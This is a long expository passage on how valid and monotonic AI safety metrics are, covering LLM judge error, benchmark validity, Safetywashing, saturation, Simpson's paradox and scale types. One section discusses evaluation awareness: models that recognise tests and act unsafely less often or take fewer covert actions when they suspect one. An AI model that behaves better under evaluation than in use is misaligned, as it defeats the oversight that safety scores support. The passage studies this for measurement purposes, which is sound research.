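In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of harmful replies of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the expected scores are 46% and 60%. The formula implies that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. So using the same judge on both systems doesn't make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both.

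Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack on two Anthropic models with two judges, which ranked the models in opposite orders. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% against Claude Haiku. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 36% against Sonnet and 64% against Haiku.

Testers can correct this error if they know t and f for each system, which they can estimate by having people label a sample of its replies. Solving the formula for α gives (score − f) / (t − f). If chatbot B's score is 3%, and its judge catches every harmful reply but flags 1% of the harmless ones, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 2%. When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If f were 0.5%, the true rate would be about 2.5%, and telling those two values of f apart takes thousands of labelled replies.

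Correcting the judge doesn't help if the requests don't test for the intended risk. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy, but the rates are weak evidence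 of that because the requests have such poor content validity.

Comparing failure rates between kinds of harm can also mislead. If a model fails on more requests about adult content than about hate speech, the test may have used harder requests for adult content. The comparison makes sense if both sets are samples of what users send, because each rate then describes how often that kind of failure happens in use.

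### Whether tests of the same risk agree

If several benchmarks measure the same risk, they should rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked models similarly. But benchmarks of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others in their own group.

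In a study of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept on how strongly two benchmarks correlate (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. A developer whose model does well on three safety tests judged by language models may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems.

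Weak agreement between these benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is invalid. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarise a newborn's condition. It adds up five signs that need not correlate with each other, and a weak correlation with the rest wouldn't be a reason to drop one. "Refusal" or "bias" may likewise cover several separate tendencies. Each benchmark might then be a valid measure of the tendency it tests, but it couldn't replace the others.

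The audit by Wang and colleagues found that some tests for AI agents agree and others disagree. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this is convergent evidence, although the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and R-Judge ranked models very differently. Of the 18 models that completed the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm gives the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it, so this small model's score may partly reflect incompetence.

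Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample of models can mislead. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores and the recognition of harmless records had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), the best-known test of discriminant validity in this field, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

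The researchers first gave each model a capabilities score. They converted the models' results on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most from model to model. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks. They then calculated the score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

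| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
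| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like additional capability tests. The negative values mean that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behaviour do not necessarily do so, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

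A high correlation with capability undermines the claim that a better score came from safety work, but it doesn't show that the test is invalid. More capable systems may really cause fewer accidents, in which case a valid test of accident risk should correlate with capability. A low correlation doesn't establish validity either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have one.

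Later work by Desai and colleagues supports the general finding but complicates it. They found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group. The correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their main findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. They also examined BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that developers score by accuracy or by a separate measure of bias. Rankings by accuracy were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Accuracy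 on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between safety scores and capability depended on the scoring formula. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, when the formula counted both the safe and the unsafe records that models recognised, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe ones. The correlation also varied with the group of models tested. More knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 over 21 models but only −0.16 over 40. A developer who claims that a safety score is independent of capability therefore needs to show it for that score and for current models.

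### How often designers check

Most benchmark designers offer limited evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resembled real work. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. Most of the benchmarks concern capabilities, and about 8% concern alignment.

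A paper with nearly the same title deals with ethics. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. About 90% of the measures fell under fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Only 27% came with a criterion for interpreting the result, such as equal approval rates for two groups. And Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to harm that users later experienced. That is a gap in predictive validity, which matters most for a risk metric because risk is about future harm. (A 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues cite, also found recurring gaps between measured behaviour and claims about risk.)

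### Models that recognise a test

Predictive validity also requires that a system behave in the test as it would in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work showing that leading models can classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance. This ability, called evaluation awareness, threatens validity if it leads a model to behave better in tests than in use.

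It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added it. But Knecht and colleagues, whose results *A Model Organism* summarises, found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The two findings concern different models and different behaviour. A model may also still recognise the test after its written reasoning about it is deleted.

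In hazardous episodes where the model's reasoning was visible, *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of those with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

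If suspicion causes that difference, it could have a large effect on a score. A model that suspected a test half the time would act unsafely in about 31.5% of test episodes, compared with 39% in use, where it suspected nothing. But the comparison is observational, and the episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards, which a model would handle more carefully anyway. *SayDo* doubts that suspicion has a systematic influence. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so.

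Counting remarks about being tested can't show that a model is unaware of the test. The GPT models in *SayDo* seldom returned their reasoning, and summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, which could mean that it had none or that it never wrote any down. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions, and checks whether apparent detection is only a reaction to the prompt's format. For a risk score, the change in behaviour is what matters. A tester can look for it by comparing replies to test requests with replies to similar requests from real users, if privacy rules allow it and such requests are common enough.

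### Concepts that people dispute

Validity assumes that there is a construct to measure. Critics can object that there isn't one for fairness, harm or safety, because people disagree about what the words mean. If nobody agrees on what fairness is, it is hard to see how a fairness score could be wrong in the way a thermometer reading can be.

The measurement theorists' reply depends on turning the background concept into a definition. People disagree about the background concept and may always do so, but a tester can still choose one meaning, write it down, and ask whether the score measures it. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this question separately from whether the definition is a good one. Both questions are necessary because a score can measure its own definition perfectly, as the hibiscus metric does, even when the definition is a bad one.

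Whether the DecodingTrust-Fair score is valid depends on how fairness is defined. In this test, a model predicts from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and its score gets worse the more its predictions differ between groups by race or sex. A model may therefore score worse because it knows about real inequalities in income. If fairness means equal rates of positive predictions, the score measures fairness as intended. People who think a fair prediction is an accurate one will reject that definition, and further testing of the model won't settle the disagreement.

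The reply rebuts the claim that validity makes no sense for contested concepts, but it also limits which scores can be compared. Two developers who define fairness differently are estimating different quantities, so their scores are not comparable even if each is valid. Comparable scores require a shared definition but not identical tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a tester needs different materials in English and French but one definition broad enough for both. A rule that requires a "fairness score" without defining fairness leaves each developer to choose a definition.

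## Monotonicity, or whether a safer system gets a better score

A metric is monotonic if a safer system never gets a worse score than a less safe one, and strictly monotonic if the safer system always gets a better score. Write s ≻ t when system s is safer than system t on the construct, and let M(s) be a score for which lower is better, such as a chatbot's failure rate. Then

monotonicity: if s ≻ t, then M(s) ≤ M(t)

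strict monotonicity: if s ≻ t, then M(s) < M(t)

The first condition is easy to meet. A rule that gives every chatbot a score of 20 meets it but fails the second.

Piorkowski and colleagues listed monotonicity among the properties of a good risk metric, giving it one sentence and citing a dictionary of mathematics. In mathematics, a monotonic function preserves the order of numbers, which is undisputed. A risk metric takes AI systems as its input, so someone has to decide which of two systems is safer before anyone can check whether the metric is monotonic.

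### Systems without a single order

Suppose 5 of chatbot A's 20 harmful answers are about weapons and 15 are about fraud, while 2 of chatbot B's 30 are about weapons and 28 are about fraud. A is safer on fraud and B on weapons. If one weapons answer is as bad as w fraud answers, A's total is 5w + 15 and B's is 2w + 28, so B is safer overall when w is greater than 13/3, or about 4.3.

Monotonicity can only require that a system get a better score than another if it is no worse on any hazard and better on at least one. It doesn't rank pairs like A and B, where each system is worse on a different hazard, so it doesn't determine w. Any metric that ranks such pairs has to weight the hazards against each other. A plain count of harmful answers gives every harmful answer the same weight, whichever hazard it involves.

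Real models can be hard to rank even within one kind of risk. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 systems on 2,400 hazardous science questions. Refusals scored zero. Other answers scored higher the more severe the question was, the more usable the answer was, and the more it added to public knowledge. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the questions and GPT-5.4 only 18.8%, so o3 had the lower average score, 0.60 compared with 1.44. But on the questions they did answer, o3 averaged 3.37 and GPT-5.4 1.78.

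So o3 is the safer of the two only while its refusals hold. If its answers stayed equally harmful, its average would overtake GPT-5.4's once its refusal rate fell below about 57%. In o3 Deep Research, an agent version, the rate was 45% and the average was 1.60. (The averages for answered questions need some caution, because the two models answered different questions.)

The order of models can also depend on the language they are tested in. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper with a benchmark in eight languages, 7 of 15 pairs of models swapped places between one language and another. These were task scores rather than safety scores, but safety rankings could change in the same way if a chatbot refuses reliably in English and poorly in Spanish.

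### Noisy scores

A noisy test can rank a clearly safer system second. If system A's true failure rate is 2% and system B's is 3%, a test that sends each 1,000 independent requests will record fewer failures for B about 7% of the time. A noisy metric can therefore be monotonic only in expectation, meaning that the safer system scores better on average over many repetitions of the test.

This version of monotonicity can hold even when the judge makes errors. The expected score from earlier, tα + f(1 − α), rises with the true failure rate α whenever the judge flags a larger share of harmful replies (t) than of harmless ones (f). So even with a poor judge, the expected scores put two systems in the right order as long as t and f are the same for both.

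Monotonicity in expectation doesn't help much when someone runs a short test once and picks the winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, describes choosing between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) using 36 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for a test of that length is about ±16 percentage points. When the developers retested with 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. Some of the fall was predictable, because the highest of several noisy scores probably belongs to a checkpoint that scored high partly by luck. The version that had looked best remained the best of its family.

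### Plateaus

A metric reaches a plateau when systems keep getting safer, or more dangerous, but the score stops changing. A chatbot that fails on one request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of scoring zero failures on a test with 1,000 requests, and one that fails on one in 10,000 has a 90% chance. Two scores of zero therefore don't show that two chatbots are equally safe. A longer test would eventually separate these two, unless its requests are so crude that both chatbots always refuse them.

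Tests of dangerous capabilities have the opposite problem, because a high score is a bad sign and scores can't exceed 100%. Under the EU Code of Practice, a "similarly safe" model must score no higher than its reference model on lightweight benchmarks. If both models answer every question correctly, the new model meets that condition even if it is far more capable.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. For each of 60 benchmarks, mostly tests of capability, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R, then calculated exp(−R²). This index is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap grows. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which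 they count as high saturation.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as one with about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.94 with the square root and 0.13 with the full 1,000. The choice hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks by saturation (the two versions have a rank correlation of 0.92). But only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation bands, so the "nearly half" finding is much weaker than the ranking.

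Cut-offs create plateaus in the middle of a scale. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a standard harm score in which a classifier estimates the probability that each of 700 replies is harmful, and the score is the share of replies above 0.4. A change that lowers one reply from 0.9 to 0.5 has no effect on the score, while a change from 0.41 to 0.39 improves it. A new version could even get a better score while its worst replies became worse. The paper therefore also reports quantiles, such as the value that 95% of the replies stay below. (Risk matrices, which sort risks into a coarse grid, can likewise put a smaller risk in a higher category.)

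Metrics that count only exact matches have the same fault. In an example from *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020), the true levels of three items are 3, 4 and 5. A system that rates them 2, 3 and 4 is closer to the truth than one that rates them 1, 2 and 3, but both systems score zero on accuracy and a perfect 1 on a correlation coefficient.

### Reversals from pooling

A score can also get worse even though a system improves on every kind of request. This can happen if testers give the old and new versions of a chatbot 1,000 prompts each, but the new version gets more hard prompts.

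| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 9 failures in 900 (1%) | 20 in 100 (20%) | 29 in 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Version 2 | 4 failures in 500 (0.8%) | 80 in 500 (16%) | 84 in 1,000 (8.4%) |

Version 2 fails less often on both easy and hard prompts, yet its overall failure rate is almost three times as high. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen if testers replace prompts that every model refuses with harder ones, or if a developer calculates the failure rate from live traffic while users are changing what they ask.

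The remedy is to give each kind of prompt the same weight for both versions. With 90% easy prompts, version 2 would score 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 16%, or 2.3%, compared with 2.9% for version 1. With half of each, the rates would be 8.4% for version 2 and 10.5% for version 1. Version 2 has a lower overall rate under any fixed weights because its rate is lower on both kinds of prompt. If it had improved on easy prompts and got worse on hard ones, the order would depend on the weights, and the testers would have to justify them.

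Differences this large between easy and hard items occur in practice. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to some source. In English, the rate was 6.6% on easy questions and 27.8% on hard ones (interval 13.9% to 41.7%). At those rates, raising the share of hard questions from 10% to 50% would increase the overall rate from 8.7% to 17.2% without any change in the models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways, with 100 simulations, and found that the mix of questions could reverse the ranking of two models.

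Pooling results can also hide damage. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context showed that fairness had worsened significantly on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous contexts.

An average over attacks also depends on what it includes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the mean success rate over eight attacks on three models was 68.3% under a keyword-based judging rule, and 62.1% when the average also included requests sent without an attack. A developer who switched from the first average to the second between two releases would appear to have made progress even if the model were no safer.

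### Scores that developers optimise

A score can track safety well across existing systems and stop doing so once developers train for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The score depends partly on safety and partly on features of the test, such as how familiar a model is with the phrasing of the requests. If no developer trains for the test, familiarity may vary little between systems, and the safer one will usually score better. Training on similar requests changes familiarity directly. Suppose B's developer does this, and B's count falls from 30 to 10 while its failure rate on other harmful requests rises from 3% to 4%. B now scores better than A even though it is less safe than before.

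Akhtar and colleagues give an example from programming, citing OpenAI's findings that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training. A model that programs better may therefore score no higher, while one with more exposure to the code may score much higher.

Their own data provide less evidence of how common this is. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, as one would expect if developers gradually adapt to a fixed test. But the trend was not statistically significant, and real progress would produce the same pattern. Benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four benchmarks with private questions.

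### Monotonicity for classifiers

Classifiers that sort items into two classes, such as a judge that labels replies as harmful or harmless, have a natural order that chatbots lack. If one judge makes all the correct decisions of another and also gets one more item right, it is better. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, use this to define monotonicity. The score must rise whenever one item moves from an error cell of the confusion matrix to a correct one. (They exclude cases in which either the true labels or the judge's labels all belong to one class.)

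Strict monotonicity requires that correcting any error improve the score. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) requires only that a correct prediction never lower the score and a wrong one never raise it. A chatbot's failure rate on harmful requests meets this weaker condition but not the strict one, since correcting a needless refusal leaves the rate unchanged. This is not a defect, because the rate is meant to measure harmful help. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) separates structural properties such as monotonicity from whether a measure suits the problem.

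Some established measures are not monotonic. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, is monotonic with two classes but not with three or more. A counterexample from Gösgens and colleagues can be read as a judge rating the severity of nine replies, of which one is mild, seven are moderate and one is severe. The judge rates the mild and severe replies correctly but calls six of the moderate ones mild, and its coefficient is 0.400. If it also calls the seventh moderate reply mild, the coefficient rises to 0.411.

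### Three properties that exclude one another

Gösgens and colleagues also consider a property called distance, which a measure has if a linear transformation can turn it into a distance d between two sets of labels. A distance is symmetric, is zero only when the two sets are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). Accuracy has this property because the share of items on which two sets of labels differ is a distance. The property is useful when nobody knows the true labels. If a judge disagrees with a human annotator on 5% of replies, and the annotator is wrong on 3%, the judge is wrong on at most 8%.

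The other property is a constant baseline, which means that random guessing gets the same expected score however many items the guesser flags. Accuracy lacks this property. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that flags 1% of replies at random has an expected accuracy of 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.0%, while one that flags half of them at random gets 50%. A judge that always answers "safe" gets 99% without detecting anything, although the formal definition excludes judges that give every item the same label.

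The paper's main theorem is that no measure for two classes can be monotonic, be a distance and have a constant baseline. To see why, take n items, with n greater than 2, of which exactly one is harmful. Suppose that some measure has all three properties, and turn it into a distance. The proof needs three values:

- p is the distance from the truth when a judge flags one item and it is the wrong one.
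- q is the distance when the judge flags two items and one of them is the harmful one.
- r is the distance when it flags two items and both are wrong.

A judge that flags one item at random is right with probability 1/n, so its expected distance from the truth is (n − 1)p/n. A judge that flags two finds the harmful item with probability 2/n, so its expected distance is (2q + (n − 2)r)/n. A constant baseline makes the two equal:

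(n − 1)p = 2q + (n − 2)r

The labels "only item 1 is harmful" and "only item 2 is harmful" are a distance p apart. Going from one to the other through the label "items 1 and 2 are harmful" takes two steps of length q, so the triangle inequality gives p ≤ 2q. Replacing 2q with p in the equation gives (n − 1)p ≥ p + (n − 2)r, and therefore p ≥ r. But flagging two wrong items is worse than flagging one, so monotonicity requires r > p, which is a contradiction.

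### Two ways out

Gösgens and colleagues rule out dropping monotonicity, because without it a higher score would not reliably mean a better classifier. The property to drop must therefore be one of the other two.

If the user gives up distance, the paper offers a family called generalised means. Let h be the number of harmful items, g the number the judge flags, and TP the number of harmful items among those it flags. Each measure in the family has the form

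(n·TP − h·g) / (a mean of h(n − h) and g(n − g))

A random guesser finds hg/n harmful items on average, so the expected numerator is zero. The members differ in which mean they use. The geometric mean gives the Matthews coefficient, and the harmonic mean, after rescaling, gives what the researchers call symmetric balanced accuracy. This is the average, over both classes, of the share of each class that the judge identifies and the share of its labels for that class that are right. It also keeps its good properties with more than two classes.

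Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful and a judge flags 10, of which 8 are harmful. Its Matthews coefficient is (8,000 − 100)/9,900, or about 0.80. Random flagging would score 0 on average. The judge's accuracy is 99.6%, barely above the 99% of a judge that always answers "safe".

A user who needs a distance can instead accept an approximate baseline. The correlation distance is the arccosine of the Matthews coefficient, divided by π. It is 0 for identical labels and 1/2 when the coefficient is zero. Because the arccosine is not linear, the expected distance varies slightly between random guessers. With 100 items, one of them harmful, flagging one item at random gives an expected distance of 0.498 and flagging 50 gives 0.500.

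The choice of measure can change practical decisions. Gösgens and colleagues made six models from a Yandex weather service rain forecast by setting six probability thresholds for predicting rain. They compared the models over 12 days and 12 forecast intervals. Accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average share of correct labels within each class) disagreed in 96.5% of comparisons, because accuracy gave better scores to models with high thresholds and balanced accuracy to those with low ones. The Matthews coefficient and symmetric balanced accuracy disagreed in 11.4% of comparisons.

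Differences were smaller on ImageNet, an image test with classes of equal size. The measures' rankings of the top ten models first differed at fifth place. On a sentiment test with unequal classes, all the measures ranked the same system first out of seven, but another system came fifth by accuracy and second by balanced accuracy.

The researchers support their analysis by noting that measures with more of the desired properties tend to agree with each other. Some of that agreement arises because the generalised means share a numerator. Their preferred measures also treat the two classes symmetrically, although missing a recipe for a nerve agent is usually much worse than flagging a harmless reply. Someone choosing a judge for dangerous requests may reasonably want a measure that penalises the first error more heavily.

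### Degrading a system on purpose

A tester can check monotonicity by making a system worse in known steps and seeing whether the score follows. Developers of capability tests already do something similar in the other direction. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project on multilingual training data, and *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, both measure whether scores rise as a model receives more training. They use Spearman's rank correlation,

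ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of checkpoints and d is the difference between a checkpoint's place in training and its place by score. *FIN-bench-v2* treats a task as reliable if ρ averages at least 0.5 over several training runs. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) applies the same idea to whole evaluation set-ups, and also checks that scores stand clear of chance and that the order of models stays stable from one checkpoint to the next.

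More training usually makes a model more capable but doesn't reliably make it safer, so testing whether a safety metric is monotonic requires changes that are certain to make the system safer or less safe. One option is to send a random share of requests to a version of the chatbot without safety training. If that version fails on half of all harmful requests, sending it 2% of them would raise chatbot A's failure rate from 2% to about 3%, the same as B's. Because the true rate rises by a known amount, the tester can learn how small an increase the metric can detect. The increases tested should be about as small as the differences that will decide a release.

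Testers can also check the judge by altering the system's replies instead of the system itself. Li and colleagues changed critical values in harmful answers, such as temperatures and concentrations, so that the procedures no longer worked. This should have lowered the harm scores, but scores from judges that gave a single overall rating barely changed. The researchers also added safety warnings while keeping the harmful content. This should have left the scores unchanged, but those from StrongReject, an established judging method, dropped sharply. The researchers' own method passed both checks, though they had designed it with such failures in mind.

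An overall trend can hide a step in the wrong direction, so it helps to compare neighbouring steps as well as the whole series. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), one model's rate of harmful replies went from 3.8% to 26.2% and then 21.7% as the researchers added 500 and then 1,000 training samples. A trend test was highly significant despite the final dip, which was small enough to be noise. For three points in that order, ρ is exactly 0.5, which would just meet the threshold used for the Finnish tests.

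The degradation must also leave replies that the judge can label correctly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on ordinary tasks and measured their safety after each of five passes through the data. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these useless replies unsafe, so losing the ability to write a sensible answer raised a model's harm score. Reading a sample of replies at each step would catch this.

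Passing the test supports monotonicity only for the kind of degradation tested. A metric may track the gradual removal of safety training and still miss a system that has learned to refuse the test's prompts. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes an altered model that two static audits could not distinguish from its base model. The researchers therefore retrained and perturbed the models, using the unaltered base and a deliberately harmful version as the two ends of the scale.

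## Scale types and the arithmetic they allow

Squaring every score leaves a strictly monotonic metric strictly monotonic. If chatbot A gives 20 harmful answers and chatbot B gives 30, their squared scores are 400 and 900. A still comes out safer, but B's score rises from 1.5 to 2.25 times A's. The metric's scale type determines whether such a ratio means anything.

### Stevens's four types

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed four scale types in 1946. Williams (2021) notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most researchers and students in psychology still learn them. Each type has permissible transformations, which are the ways to re-code the scores without losing information. Most of the AI examples below come from Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

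| Scale type | Permissible transformations | What the scores show | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one re-coding | Same or different | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Also which is higher | Place on a leaderboard; OpenAI's capability levels High and Critical |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Also how differences compare | A capability score from a latent-trait model |
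| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Also how many times as large | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the levels, so a tester could code High as 1 and Critical, the more dangerous level, as either 2 or 100. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps, but the unit and the zero point can change. Temperature is the usual example, since converting Celsius to Fahrenheit with F = 1.8C + 32 changes both. On a ratio scale only the unit can change, so a training run that takes twice as many hours as another also takes twice as many seconds.

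Stevens also listed the statistics that suit each scale type. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives his principle that people should use only statistics that are invariant when they switch between legitimate sets of numbers. He allowed the most frequent category on a nominal scale, added the median for ordinal scales and the mean and standard deviation for interval scales, and reserved the geometric mean for ratio scales.

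### Rods, numbers and two theorems

Stevens's list doesn't explain how to find out which type a metric belongs to. The representational theory of measurement does, and Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, introduce it with a set of rods. Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one, without using numbers. A scale of length is a mapping φ from rods to numbers that preserves both observations:

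- φ(a) > φ(b) exactly when rod a is longer than rod b
- φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

In the theory, establishing a scale requires two theorems. A representation theorem gives the conditions under which such a mapping exists. For rods, one condition is that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. A uniqueness theorem gives the relationship between any two mappings that preserve the same observations, which determines the scale type. For rods, any other mapping that preserves the observations is φ multiplied by a positive constant, so length is a ratio scale.

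Squaring the lengths of rods would preserve their order, but the squares would not add up when rods are joined end to end. Rods of 2 and 3 units make a rod of 5 units, whose square is 25, while the squares of 2 and 3 add up to 13. If people could compare the lengths of rods but could not join them or compare differences in length, the squares would work just as well and length would be an ordinal scale. The scale type therefore depends on what people can observe about the objects, and two columns of numbers that look alike can belong to different types.

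A tester can observe which of two chatbots fails on more requests. The tester can also join two lists of requests, and the number of failures on the joined list is the sum of the failures on each. But there is no similar way to add the dangers of two chatbots, or even to observe which chatbot is more dangerous.

### Statements that survive re-coding

A statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. A meaningful statement can still be false. Ferrante and colleagues give the example "A mouse weighs more than an elephant", which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

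Comparing averages is not meaningful on an ordinal scale, because recoding the labels can reverse the result even when their order stays the same. Ferrante and colleagues show this with the EU's sweetness classes for sparkling wine, which they treat as ordered labels and code by the most sugar each class allows, in grams per litre. Winery X has five bottles coded 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and winery Y has five coded 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. X has the higher average, at 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring the codes keeps the classes in order, but Y then has the higher average, at 534.2 against 305.8. Averages of severity ratings have the same problem. Comparing medians is meaningful, since X has the higher median under either coding.

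However, if each of X's scores, sorted by size, is at least as high as Y's score at the same rank, no increasing re-coding can give Y the higher average. The wineries fail this condition only because of Y's sweetest bottle. On an interval scale the condition is unnecessary, because a re-coding turns an average m into am + b, which preserves the order of any two averages.

"The update improved A twice as much as it improved B" compares differences. This is meaningful on an interval scale, where a score x can be rescaled to ax + b, because b disappears when one score is subtracted from another and a cancels when one difference is divided by another. For example, if Rome and Oslo are at 20°C and 10°C one day and 12°C and 7°C another, the first difference is twice the second. In Fahrenheit the differences are 18 and 9 degrees, so the ratio is still two. The comparison isn't meaningful on an ordinal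 scale, where re-coding can stretch one gap and shrink another.

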